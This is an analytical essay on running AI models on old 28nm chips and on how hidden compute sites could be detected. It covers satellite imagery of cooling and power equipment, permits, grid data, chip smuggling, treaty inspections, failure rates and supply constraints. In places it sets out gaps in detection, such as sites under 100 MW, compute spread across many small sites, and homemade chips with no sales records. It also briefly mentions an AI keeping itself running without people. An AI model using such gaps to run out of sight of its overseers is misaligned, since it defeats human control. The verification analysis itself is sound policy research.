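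Serving software can improve faster still. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, reported a 100-fold performance improvement in 26 days for DeepSeek's newer V4 model. A gain that large probably means the software performed poorly at the start, so it is unlikely to repeat every month. It also suggests that a new 28nm chip, with no community of programmers behind it, could perform terribly at first. V4 has 1.6 trillion weights. Holding them in 8-bit form would take 133 port dies, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 needs. Developers have used part of the efficiency gains to make models larger.

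The frontier cluster's owner gets the same improvements, so the ratio between the two sides doesn't change. It may get worse for the 28nm site, because researchers develop new methods on the newest hardware. DeepSeek's savings rely on 8-bit floating point, which the port would have but the M40 doesn't, and on fast links between chips, where the port is weakest. At 51 copies per H100e, Cluster B could run 51 million copies of DeepSeek's model while the 28nm site ran 100,000.

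That ratio of 500 to one is what counts in a contest between the two, but Byrnes argues that it is the wrong measure for some dangers. Whether an AI could engineer a pandemic or keep itself running without people depends on its absolute ability, and he thinks one or a few very capable copies might be enough. If he is right, each halving of the compute requirement means more old hardware could run such an AI, however far ahead the largest clusters are.

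## Could such a facility go unnoticed?

A 28nm site as powerful as Cluster A would be very hard to miss. It would draw 1.0 to 1.7 GW, and researchers already use commercial satellite images to track sites a tenth of that size. A site that only runs an existing model would be much easier to overlook, since 100,000 copies of DeepSeek's model would need 19 to 34 MW. Spotting a site also doesn't establish its purpose, because a Bitcoin mine can look much like an AI cluster from above.

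### What an observer can see

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the site has to get rid of. At most large AI data centres, the cooling equipment stands outdoors, on the roof or along the walls. Epoch AI writes that it is "hard to hide the massive chillers", and its researchers use them to estimate a site's power.

An analyst first identifies a site's type of cooling from a satellite image. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans, while cooling towers have a few large ones. The analyst counts the units and their fans, then estimates cooling capacity using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, the analyst divides this capacity by an overhead factor to get the IT power, then multiplies by the PUE to get the facility power.

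At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, from which the model estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the building corresponds to about 212 MW.

In other cases, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of a reference figure, but Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, which makes the match weaker evidence of accuracy. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or twice the estimate. Misidentifying the type of cooling can also cause large errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

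The port version of Cluster A would need 23 to 57 Omaha-sized towers at about 30 MW each, compared with five to seven for the H100 version. However, some buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, such as Amazon's standard design, which has no visible fans and can still house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks get denser, but the port's racks would be no denser than ordinary ones. An observer looking for a 28nm site would therefore do well to check the number of buildings and the power equipment as closely as the cooling.

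Power equipment is fairly easy to recognise. Backup generators look like rows of plain boxes beside the building, and a substation usually looks like a grey yard full of metal frames, though in China and in hot countries it may be indoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the example of xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply about 150 MW. Images showed another of roughly the same size, which suggested a further 150 MW, and this matched the utility's announcements.

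Gas turbines stand out too. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in Memphis, but photographs taken from a hired plane showed 35 by April 2025. After local complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from that October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines xAI was by then allowed to run.

Power plants can also be some distance from the computers they supply. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI still identified them.

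### Building it takes years

Construction may be the easiest stage to spot. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, and free satellite images with a resolution of ten metres can show land being cleared. In April 2025, the developer of a planned 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show how many rows of racks a hall will hold.

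The 100 MW Ajman site covers 100,000 m². At the same density, the port version of Cluster A would cover about a square kilometre or more.

Permits and company statements give details that images can't show. In the United States, data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications list the number of generators and the power of each. Some also include building plans and the owner's name. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at Stargate Abilene, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW.

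These results come mostly from sites whose owners were not trying to hide them. Epoch AI usually learns about a site from news, company announcements or other databases, then looks for it in images. It has also found some by searching an area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. While studying Meta's site in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

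A state building a secret site would publish no permits or press releases, so an observer would have to search without a starting point. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to such a search. It gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing a country of a million square kilometres once would cost at least about $15 million. Free, less detailed images could narrow the search, since a square kilometre of cleared land is visible in them. Experience so far is good evidence that observers can measure a large site after finding it, but weaker evidence that they would find it quickly.

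### Heat and electricity

Thermal cameras can show whether a site is running. SatVu, a British company, released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu said it could tell from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards which parts of the site were active. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com article, SatVu didn't name the mine, but Rockdale has one that uses 700 MW. The image probably dates from 2023, before the satellite failed.

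That demonstration covered one very large site at a known location. The port version of Cluster A would give off more heat than the mine, so the same camera should be able to detect it. We can infer little from the image about whether a 20 MW site would stand out from the factories around it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also suggests looking at electricity use. A government could obtain another country's grid data through spying, or use devices to measure activity on the grid. Economists have similarly compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to check whether the official figures were too high.

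National electricity totals would be more useful for detecting the facility in a smaller country. The port version of Cluster A would add 0.2 to 0.3% to the average load on the American grid, which would be too little to distinguish from normal changes. It would add 3 to 5% in Britain, and in New Zealand it would equal 14 to 24% of peak demand. But the local grid operator would know about a gigawatt customer in any of these countries, because it would have to connect the customer or work around its private power plant. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported its new large loads in 2024, and many were data centres.

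Wasil and colleagues also propose estimating a site's computing from its energy use, though they warn that such rough measurements may only catch large violations. Old chips add another problem, because chips differ greatly in how much computing they do with the same electricity. An observer can calculate the most computing a site could do by assuming it has the newest chips, but a 28nm site would do far less.

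### Orders and people

Customs data can show a sudden rise in AI chip imports, and banks can flag unusually large payments to chipmakers. These methods work best for a country that buys its chips abroad. If a country made its own chips at 28nm, those chips would not appear in customs data.

Other orders could still attract attention. The port version of Cluster A needs around 16 million graphics memory chips of a decade-old type, 35,000 to 61,000 racks, and $8–15 billion of buildings, power equipment and utility connections. A country could make all of this itself, but that would involve many more companies.

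Each of those companies employs people who might talk. Wasil and colleagues recommend rewards, legal protection and anonymous ways to report, and they include contractors and local residents among the possible sources. Their model is the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. It awarded $83 million to three people whose information about Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. A secretive government could stop its workers from contacting anyone, so the paper suggests regular interviews in person, which would require the government's agreement.

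### What 10, 100 and 1,000 MW would hold

An observer who measures a site's power can use the same estimates to work out how much computing it could hold. The table uses 1.2 kW of facility power per H100e for the newest Nvidia sites, 2.0 kW for H100s, 10 to 17 kW for the port and 89 kW for M40s.

| Hardware | H100e in 10 MW | H100e in 100 MW | H100e in 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips of 2026 | 8,400 | 84,000 | 840,000 |
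| Nvidia H100 | 4,900 | 49,000 | 490,000 |
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | 3,400 | 34,000 | 340,000 |
| First TPU, INT8, peak speed | 1,300 | 13,000 | 130,000 |
| 28nm port | 590–1,000 | 5,900–10,000 | 59,000–100,000 |
| Tesla M40 | 110 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

The 2026 and Huawei rows use Epoch AI's 8-bit count and the port's row uses a 16-bit count, but this difference is small compared with the gaps between the rows.

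Epoch AI sets no fixed minimum size for its database, but says it could miss many sites under 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of computing. The Federation of American Scientists limits its guide to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may sit in existing buildings and lack the usual signs. So 100 MW is a reasonable estimate of the size below which detection from public information starts to become unreliable, though intelligence agencies presumably do better.

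A cluster of 20,000 H100e, about ten times what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, would need 24 MW with 2026 chips or 41 MW with H100s, both well under the marker. The port would need 200 to 340 MW, and M40s about 1.8 GW. The cluster would be hard to find if it used the newer chips, but on the older process it would be one of the larger industrial sites in most countries.

This effect is strongest between about 6,000 and 84,000 H100e. Below that range, even the port stays under 100 MW, and above it, the newest chips exceed 100 MW too. Better chip design would raise the lower limit. Matching Cluster A with the simulated Galileo chip, scaled back to 28nm, would take roughly 0.6 GW, so about 17,000 H100e would fit within 100 MW, still only a third as many as with H100s.

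Wasil and colleagues doubt that remote methods would reliably find underground sites or computing spread over many small sites. Old chips make the second less of a concern, at least for large totals. At 10 MW per site, 100,000 H100e would take 12 sites with 2026 chips but 100 to 170 with port hardware. Each extra site needs its own power supply and staff, and gives observers another chance to notice the operation. Training a single model across the sites would also require sending data over long distances, though separate copies of a finished model wouldn't need to exchange much.

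Small sites matter because running a model takes little power. Ten megawatts of port hardware could run 30,000 to 50,000 copies of DeepSeek's model at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved on its own fleet. Training that model from scratch on the port in the two months DeepSeek took would need 20 to 35 MW. Someone who needs only a few thousand copies of an existing model could therefore run them on 28nm chips without building a conspicuous facility.

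### Recognising what a site is for

Someone who sees a 700 MW site full of fans can tell that it uses a lot of electricity, but can't tell from the outside whether the chips are training a model, running one, simulating the weather or, as in Rockdale, mining Bitcoin. A thermal image also couldn't distinguish a port site of that power, which would hold 41,000 to 72,000 H100e, from a site with the newest Nvidia chips, which would hold about 590,000.

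Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use because it is hard to work out the type or number of chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images are still good for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. The two positions are largely compatible, since images can show the size of a site but reveal little about what goes on indoors.

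Epoch AI deals with the gap by assuming that a site holds whatever chips its owner was buying a few months earlier. This is sensible for Microsoft or Google, but it would greatly overestimate the capacity of a 28nm site. If an analyst assumed 2026 Nvidia chips, the port version of Cluster A would appear to hold 820,000 to 1.4 million H100e, 8 to 14 times its real capacity. A government watching for dangerous AI projects would then treat the site as one of the largest in the world and would presumably be more likely to scrutinize it.

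A port site would spread its power over dozens of low-density buildings, which would suggest to an observer that its chips are less efficient. This would be weak evidence of old hardware, because some owners prefer such buildings.

Inspections would give a much better answer, if the country allows them. Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds. Inspectors could check the size and equipment of data centres. At chip factories, they could check how many chips are made and whether the chips follow the agreed rules. At AI companies, they could interview staff and audit the records of training runs. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections, and an AI agreement could work the same way.

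The paper also considers chips that report their own location or use. Chipmakers have to build in this feature, and old GPUs don't have it. A government making its own 28nm chips could leave it out, so inspectors would have to count the chips by hand.

### How much computing goes uncounted?

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier, its estimate was 15%. The rest may be missing because the database concentrates on large sites, the United States and sites that opened in 2024 or later, rather than because it is hidden. Epoch AI estimates the total from chip sales, so it knows roughly how many chips exist without knowing where they all are.

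Chip smuggling is better evidence that people can hide computing on purpose. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock of AI chips and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with court cases and news investigations, which allege that about 300,000 H100e of chips were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI adjusts this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undiscovered cases, which gives a central estimate of 530,000. The second starts with the number of dealers reporters have found in China and how much each sells, and gives 700,000.

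The assumption about undiscovered cases matters most for the first route. The model's central guess is that 25% of smuggling becomes known, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured the real share for chips. The second route also adjusts for smuggling that reporters can't see, but by much less, because Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find. The two routes give similar answers, which makes the overall estimate somewhat more believable. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, reported that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian trading routes.

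This evidence shows that people can move many small batches of chips without anyone counting them, but not that large sites escape notice. One dealer in China said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and these could go unnoticed in ordinary server rooms. A $120 million order of 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia's staff.

Small batches of modern chips are valuable because each chip does so much computing. The 660,000 smuggled H100e together would need about 0.8 to 1.3 GW of site power, spread across many buyers and buildings. The same computing on the port would take 6 to 11 GW and 11 million dies, too many to distribute among server rooms in lots of a few hundred.

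### A covert project under a treaty

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. The project had to estimate how much computing either side could keep out of the agreement.

One of the scenario's supplements, quoted in a reader's comment on the project's post *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates how much AI computing China could divert without the United States getting clear evidence of it. If China started a competent effort a year before the deal, the 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, with a median of 1.5 million H100e. A project member stressed that this figure doesn't allow for the chance that someone discovers the chips later. According to the post, many on the team had different intuitions about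 covert projects and remain very uncertain.

Other accounts of the plan give similar numbers, but they all derive from the same project, so their agreement isn't independent support. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as whole cities, and inspectors can use sales records to find the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, put about 99% of AI computing in large data centres that their owners could declare. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultancy's guide, reports that in the scenario about 1% of chip sales have no traceable destination, and satellite images later reveal half of those.

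As a rough outside check, Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, 3% of the world's chips, is more than twice the top of the scenario's range. But the scenario assumes that governments enforce the rules competently, and some smuggled chips are probably in large, visible sites. The gap suggests that the scenario's figure depends heavily on good enforcement.

A covert project with 1.5 million H100e would need about 1.8 GW with 2026 chips and 15 to 26 GW with the 28nm port, which is more than New York City's peak demand. That power demand alone seems enough to rule out a hidden 28nm project of this size. The chips themselves would be harder to track, however, because the plan's accounting starts with records of chip sales, and a country that made and used its own 28nm chips would have no sales to record.

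According to Hamamoto, the scenario requires companies to declare their chips if they have bought more than 10,000 H100e, and later accounts for every company with more than about 2,800. On the port, 10,000 H100e would draw 100 to 170 MW, so an observer might spot an undeclared site of about that size in satellite images. A site with 2,800 H100e would draw 27 to 48 MW, and images would be much less reliable than records for finding it.

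Whether such small amounts matter depends on how much computing a dangerous AI needs. The reader who quoted the supplement pointed out that 1.5 million H100e is enormous if a human-level mind needs only one. The project replied that algorithms spread to secret projects but chips don't, which is why its plan increases computing while holding algorithms back. Alexander writes that no agreement of this kind can work once someone can train a dangerous AI on hardware that a university could afford, because anyone might have a few supercomputers somewhere. With 28nm chips, that point would come later, because algorithms would first have to improve enough to make up for the chips' higher power use.

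### Would the chip factory stand out?

Alexander argues that controlling the supply of new chips is easy because only a few factories can make AI chips, and all are in the United States, China or countries close to them. This is a good argument for the most advanced processes but a much weaker one at 28nm, where many more factories could make the chips and the machines don't have to come from a single Dutch supplier.

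Wasil and colleagues think remote sensing could identify chip factories from their appearance and heat. With a 28nm factory, it is again harder to know what it makes than to find it. The factory may have been openly producing car controllers and radio chips for fifteen years. Switching some lines to AI chips would change nothing on the outside, and a large factory could make the logic wafers for the port version of Cluster A in only about 20 days.

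Customers might notice before satellite images revealed anything. Making the port dies for Cluster B would occupy a large factory for seven months, delaying orders for carmakers and electronics companies. An inspector inside the factory could detect the work more easily, because a port die is about 600 mm², has the same arithmetic circuit repeated across much of it, and looks quite unlike a radio chip. The inspector would need to see the masks or wafers, though, as counting the wafers that leave the building would not be enough.

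For smaller projects, watching the factory from outside would be almost useless. A factory making 50,000 wafers a month could produce the 630 logic wafers needed to run 100,000 copies of DeepSeek's model in about nine hours.

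## Could it be kept running?

A rich state could probably keep the port version of Cluster A running. The site would use 9 to 15 TWh of electricity a year, costing about $0.7–1.2 billion, and a small factory could make the replacement chips. It is harder to get the power supply, because the equipment takes years to arrive, and to train on a cluster where something fails every few minutes. An AI system working without people would also have to maintain the industries that supply the site.

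### The electricity bill

A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh, or 8.76 billion kWh. The figures below are for a site that runs at full power all year and pays 8 cents per kWh, roughly what American industrial customers pay.

Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. Nobody sells the port, so its price is a guess. The logic silicon in each die would cost $60 to $100, and $500 to $1,000 seems reasonable once memory, packaging, a circuit board and a share of the server are included. The M40 row uses the same guess for newly made cards.

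| Cluster A built from | Site power (GW) | Electricity (TWh a year) | Electricity ($ billion a year) | Hardware ($ billion) | Years until electricity costs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 28nm port | 1.0–1.7 | 9–15 | 0.7–1.2 | 0.9–1.7 | 0.7–2.4 |
| Tesla M40 | 8.9 | 78 | 6.2 | 7–15 | 1.2–2.3 |

An H100's electricity would take 18 years to cost as much as its hardware, and nobody keeps one that long, so for modern chips the hardware costs far more than the electricity. For old chips, electricity costs more than the hardware within about two and a half years, and more than the port's logic wafers alone in one to three months. Real sites average 60–80% of full power, which would lengthen these times somewhat.

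The port isn't cheap to build either. According to Epoch AI, a dollar buys 2.3 times as much computing when spent on Nvidia's GB300 as on an H100, which works out at about $11,000 per H100e. The port's hardware would cost $8,500–17,000 per H100e, on the same guess as above. The computing a dollar buys has also grown by about 49% a year since 2023, while a 28nm design would improve much more slowly. The port therefore makes sense only for someone who can't buy modern chips.

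Buildings and power equipment would cost more than either, at $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or as much as twelve years of electricity. This strengthens the case for running the port at a lower voltage, which takes 28 dies per H100e instead of 17. The extra 1.1 million dies would cost $0.6–1.1 billion, but the site would need about 0.24 GW less IT power, which would save $2.9 billion on buildings and equipment, in addition to the savings on electricity.

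A customer this large can also push up the price it pays. The energy economist Severin Borenstein estimated that data centres had added 2–3 cents per kWh to retail prices in PJM, the grid that serves Washington, D.C. and all or part of 13 states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). If the port site paid that increase, its bill would rise by $0.2–0.4 billion a year. It might pay less, because data centres usually connect straight to the high-voltage grid and don't pay for local lines.

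### Waiting for power

A large factory could make the port's logic wafers in under three weeks, but the site would then wait years for electricity.

Transformers change the voltage between a power station, the grid and the site. In the US, the wait for one has grown in four years from about six months to more than two years (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). A mid-2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a generator to the grid, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units and a price rise of about 80% in five years.

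Some brokers dispute that there is a real transformer shortage and blame the way utilities buy, Power Magazine reports. If they are right, a builder willing to use unfamiliar suppliers or refurbished units could move faster. But in a Johns Hopkins University study that Tuddenham describes, Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao projected that, if demand stays high, the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years, and about 25% short if unstable trading partners cut supplies of materials by up to 70%. A country under sanctions could face something like the larger shortfall, although the figures depend on American factories and mines.

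A site can also generate its own power, but gas turbines are just as hard to get. A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global that deliveries now take five years and that order books are full through 2030 (*Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). S&P Global also found that Siemens Energy had no free slots before fiscal 2028. GE Vernova is selling slots for 2030 to 2032 (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*).

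Turbine prices are rising too. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* cites a Wood Mackenzie projection of $600 per kilowatt by 2027, almost three times the 2019 price. At that price, turbines would cost $0.6–1.0 billion for the port site, about six times as much as its logic wafers, and $5.3 billion for the M40 site. Companies already order turbines on about that scale. GE Vernova has a contract for slightly less than 8 GW at one SoftBank site in Ohio, but it doesn't expect shipments to pick up until 2028 and 2029.

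Grid connections take about as long. Large European data centres wait 6.1 years on average, and only 1% get connected within a year, according to a survey in TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected*. AVK, the company behind the survey, sells on-site power equipment, so it benefits from gloomy figures. New power plants in America have similar waits. Those that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Advanced Energy United (2026), an industry association, puts the median at five years in 2025, three times as long as in 2005.

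Borenstein thinks the queues overstate demand, because developers file the same project with several utilities and build it wherever power comes first. But he argues that manufacturers can't supply enough equipment to meet even the real demand. Local opposition and shortages of skilled workers also delay projects, including those of big technology companies, according to Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

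These waits apply to a buyer who joins the queue, but a government can order a utility to serve its project first or take over a site that already has power. For example, the site of the 700 MW Bitcoin mine in Rockdale could supply 40–70% of the power that the port version of Cluster A needs.

### How often something would break

Most large training runs are synchronous, which means every chip has to finish its part of a step before any chip can start the next. If one server fails, the whole job stops, and the operators restart it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

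Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s in 2024, and hardware caused 78% of the failures, according to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025). A later Meta run used about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, again with 78% caused by hardware, and that the GPUs still spent 95–97% of the time training.

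At 100,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting takes 10 of those minutes, which leaves 8 for training, or 44% of the time. Failures are more frequent than simple scaling implies, since 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 eight-GPU servers would mean one every 50 minutes at that size. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites another estimate of about 30 minutes.

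The arithmetic behind such estimates is simple:

time between failures = average life of one part ÷ number of parts

In an example from *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPU clusters, a cluster with 100,000 network links loses its first one in under half an hour if each link lasts five years on average. The same formula gives a minute and a half for 1.7 million links, one for each port die.

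Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer used 28nm GPUs, and its records cover 19,319 of them. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting failures, reports that 3,093 first failed with a memory error that the chip could detect but not correct, and another 1,127 when the server lost contact with the GPU. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) notes that Titan ran for nearly seven years and that both kinds of failure often led to a replacement. So 22% of the GPUs failed in one of these ways, or about 4% a year. The true annual rate was probably a little higher, since some GPUs joined the machine late.

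| Failure rate from | Failures per chip per year | 100,000 H100s | 1.7 million port dies | 14.5 million M40s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, two kinds of GPU failure | 0.04 | 2.4 hours | 8 minutes | 1 minute |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs, all causes | 0.1 | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 21 seconds |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs, all causes | 0.3 | 18 minutes | 1 minute | 7 seconds |

The Titan row leaves out servers, networks and software, so it understates how often a whole cluster would fail. Meta's rates may be too high for the port, because high-bandwidth memory caused 23% of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU run and the port wouldn't use it. Rates also vary a lot between clusters and over time. They varied sevenfold within one cluster of 16,000 Nvidia A100s, according to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers cut their cluster's daily failure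 rate from 2% to 0.1% by fixing recurring faults and leaving out machines that had failed before.

Even so, ordinary synchronous training would not work on the port. The next failure would usually arrive before the ten-minute restart had finished.

Salpekar and colleagues avoid full restarts by dividing the cluster into groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a server fails, only its group drops out, and the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause for the other groups from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. A three-minute pause is still too long if a group rejoins every one to three minutes.

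The builder could have all the failed groups rejoin together once an hour. If the port cluster has about 100 groups of 16,384 dies, the group size from the GTX 580 simulation, then at Meta's lower failure rate 18% of the groups would fail in any hour. The cluster would keep about 86% of its output, counting the time lost to the hourly pause. At the higher rate, 42% would fail and it would keep about 73%. These estimates assume that spare servers are ready within the hour and that the pause doesn't grow with the cluster. Dropping groups also changes how much data each training step uses. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant effect on the finished model, but they extrapolated that from experiments with 256 GPUs.

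Chips that give wrong answers without reporting an error are a worse problem. These errors caused six interruptions in Meta's 54 days of Llama 3 records, and Google estimated one every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In the 32,000-GPU run, Meta traced 37 interruptions with numerical errors to seven servers, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. The run had 678 interruptions in all, which implies that it lasted about 74 days at its average interruption rate. The port would have 53 times as many servers, so at the same rate engineers would have to find about five faulty ones every day. They could not do that by hand, so the builder would need software that regularly repeats calculations on different servers and compares the results.

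Failures matter much less for a site that only runs trained models, because a failed server stops only the model copies it holds.

### Replacement chips

Many interruptions end with a restart and no new chip, so counting them overstates how many replacements the site would need. Titan's 4% a year is a reasonable low figure. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed manufacturer repairs. That gives a high figure of 24–60% a year, though it probably includes cables, power supplies and other parts.

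| Dies replaced each year | Port dies | Port logic wafers | M40s | M40 logic wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 68,000 | 1,300 | 580,000 | 11,000 |
| 10% | 170,000 | 3,300 | 1.45 million | 28,000 |
| 30% | 510,000 | 10,000 | 4.35 million | 85,000 |

The port would also need about half as many memory wafers as logic wafers. A line making 1,000 wafers a month could replace the port's logic dies even if 30% needed replacing each year, but could keep up with the M40s only if 4% did. A pilot line making 30 wafers a month couldn't support either one, but it could support the 32,000 dies that run 100,000 copies of DeepSeek's model, which would need 25 to 190 logic wafers a year for replacements.

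The builder could stockpile spares instead of keeping a factory running. Ten years of replacements at 10% a year would take another 33,000 logic wafers, which a large factory could make in three more weeks before going back to its usual customers. The stock would also have to include memory, circuit boards, power supplies and fans.

Fitting the parts takes modest labour. At Meta's lower rate, the port would have about 490 interruptions a day. If each took an hour of work, about 60 technicians working eight-hour shifts could handle them. The M40 version would need about 520 technicians.

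Cooler chips should last longer. On Titan, GPUs in the top cage of each cabinet failed sooner than those in the bottom cage, and other researchers have linked the machine's GPU failures to heat. This is another reason to run the port below full voltage.

### What the factory needs

Chip factories use a lot of electricity, but very little compared with a cluster of old chips. *ECO-CHIP* (2023), a model of the carbon footprint of chips, uses 0.8 to 3.5 kWh per square centimetre across different nodes. The figure rises steadily from 28nm to 3nm in *Embodied Carbon Accounting through Spatial-Temporal Embodied Carbon Models* (2023), so 28nm belongs near the bottom of the range. At 0.8 kWh, a 300mm wafer takes about 570 kWh. A cautious round figure of 1,000 kWh gives:

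- all the port's wafers, logic and memory: 49,000 × 1,000 kWh = 49 GWh, or one to two days of the site's own consumption
- replacements at 10% a year: 4,900 × 1,000 kWh = 4.9 GWh a year, or an average of 0.6 MW
- a factory making 50,000 wafers a month: 600 GWh a year, or 68 MW

A small factory would use more electricity per wafer than this, because its clean room needs power however few wafers it makes. Fans replace the air about a hundred times an hour, and a medium-sized factory uses as much electricity as 7,000 to 8,000 American homes, according to *Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency* (2023). That is roughly 9 MW, so even a factory making only replacements would add less than 1% to the port site's power.

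This fits older research on ordinary processors. *Challenges and complexities in application of LCA approaches* (2014) cites a finding that 45nm chips used 94% of their lifetime energy in operation, about 440 kWh each. A port die running continuously would use that much in three to four weeks, counting its share of server and cooling energy.

Money and materials are a greater burden than electricity. A factory typically costs around $4 billion, according to the simulation paper, far more than the port's wafers cost. It also needs a continuous supply of polished silicon, very pure gases and water, light-sensitive coatings, and spare parts for hundreds of machines.

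### Keeping up with the largest sites

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single AI site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. When Epoch varied the data to allow for errors, yearly growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

Cluster A matched the record in September 2024. If a builder had started a copy that month and taken 18 months, the quick end of the usual range, the copy would have opened in March 2026, when the record was about 690,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e, or 37 times Cluster A, in January 2028, although sites often open late.

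Suppose the builder tries to keep pace from the day a 28nm Cluster A opens as the largest site in the world:

| Years after opening | H100e needed | Port logic wafers made that year | Total site power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 33,000 | 1.0–1.7 |
| 1 | 330,000 | 76,000 | 3.3–5.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 million | 250,000 | 11–19 |
| 3 | 3.6 million | 830,000 | 36–61 |

By the third year, the project would need more than a large factory's full output and 25 to 43 GW of new power in a single year. The United States added less than 50 GW of generating capacity in 2024. With 2026 Nvidia chips, the entire site would need about 4 GW. Even at 2.3-fold growth, the port would need 12 to 21 GW after three years.

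The owners of modern sites may not keep up this pace either. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend. But a 28nm builder would hit the power limit several years earlier. This matters to a state that wants to compete at the frontier, but much less to someone who wants to run a particular model, because that model doesn't need more hardware as the frontier moves on.

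### Who could carry the burden?

A state could probably bear the burden. Engineers know the 28nm process well, and many factories have the equipment. Once built, the port version of Cluster A would cost $0.7–1.2 billion a year for electricity and probably less than $0.5 billion for replacement parts. Governments spend that much on single research programmes. The years of waiting for power are a serious delay, but a government can shorten the wait by putting its own project ahead of other customers.

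Many factories own the lithography machines that 28nm needs, but only ASML and Nikon make them in quantity. A country cut off from both could keep its existing lines running for years by taking parts from spare machines, but it could not easily build new ones.

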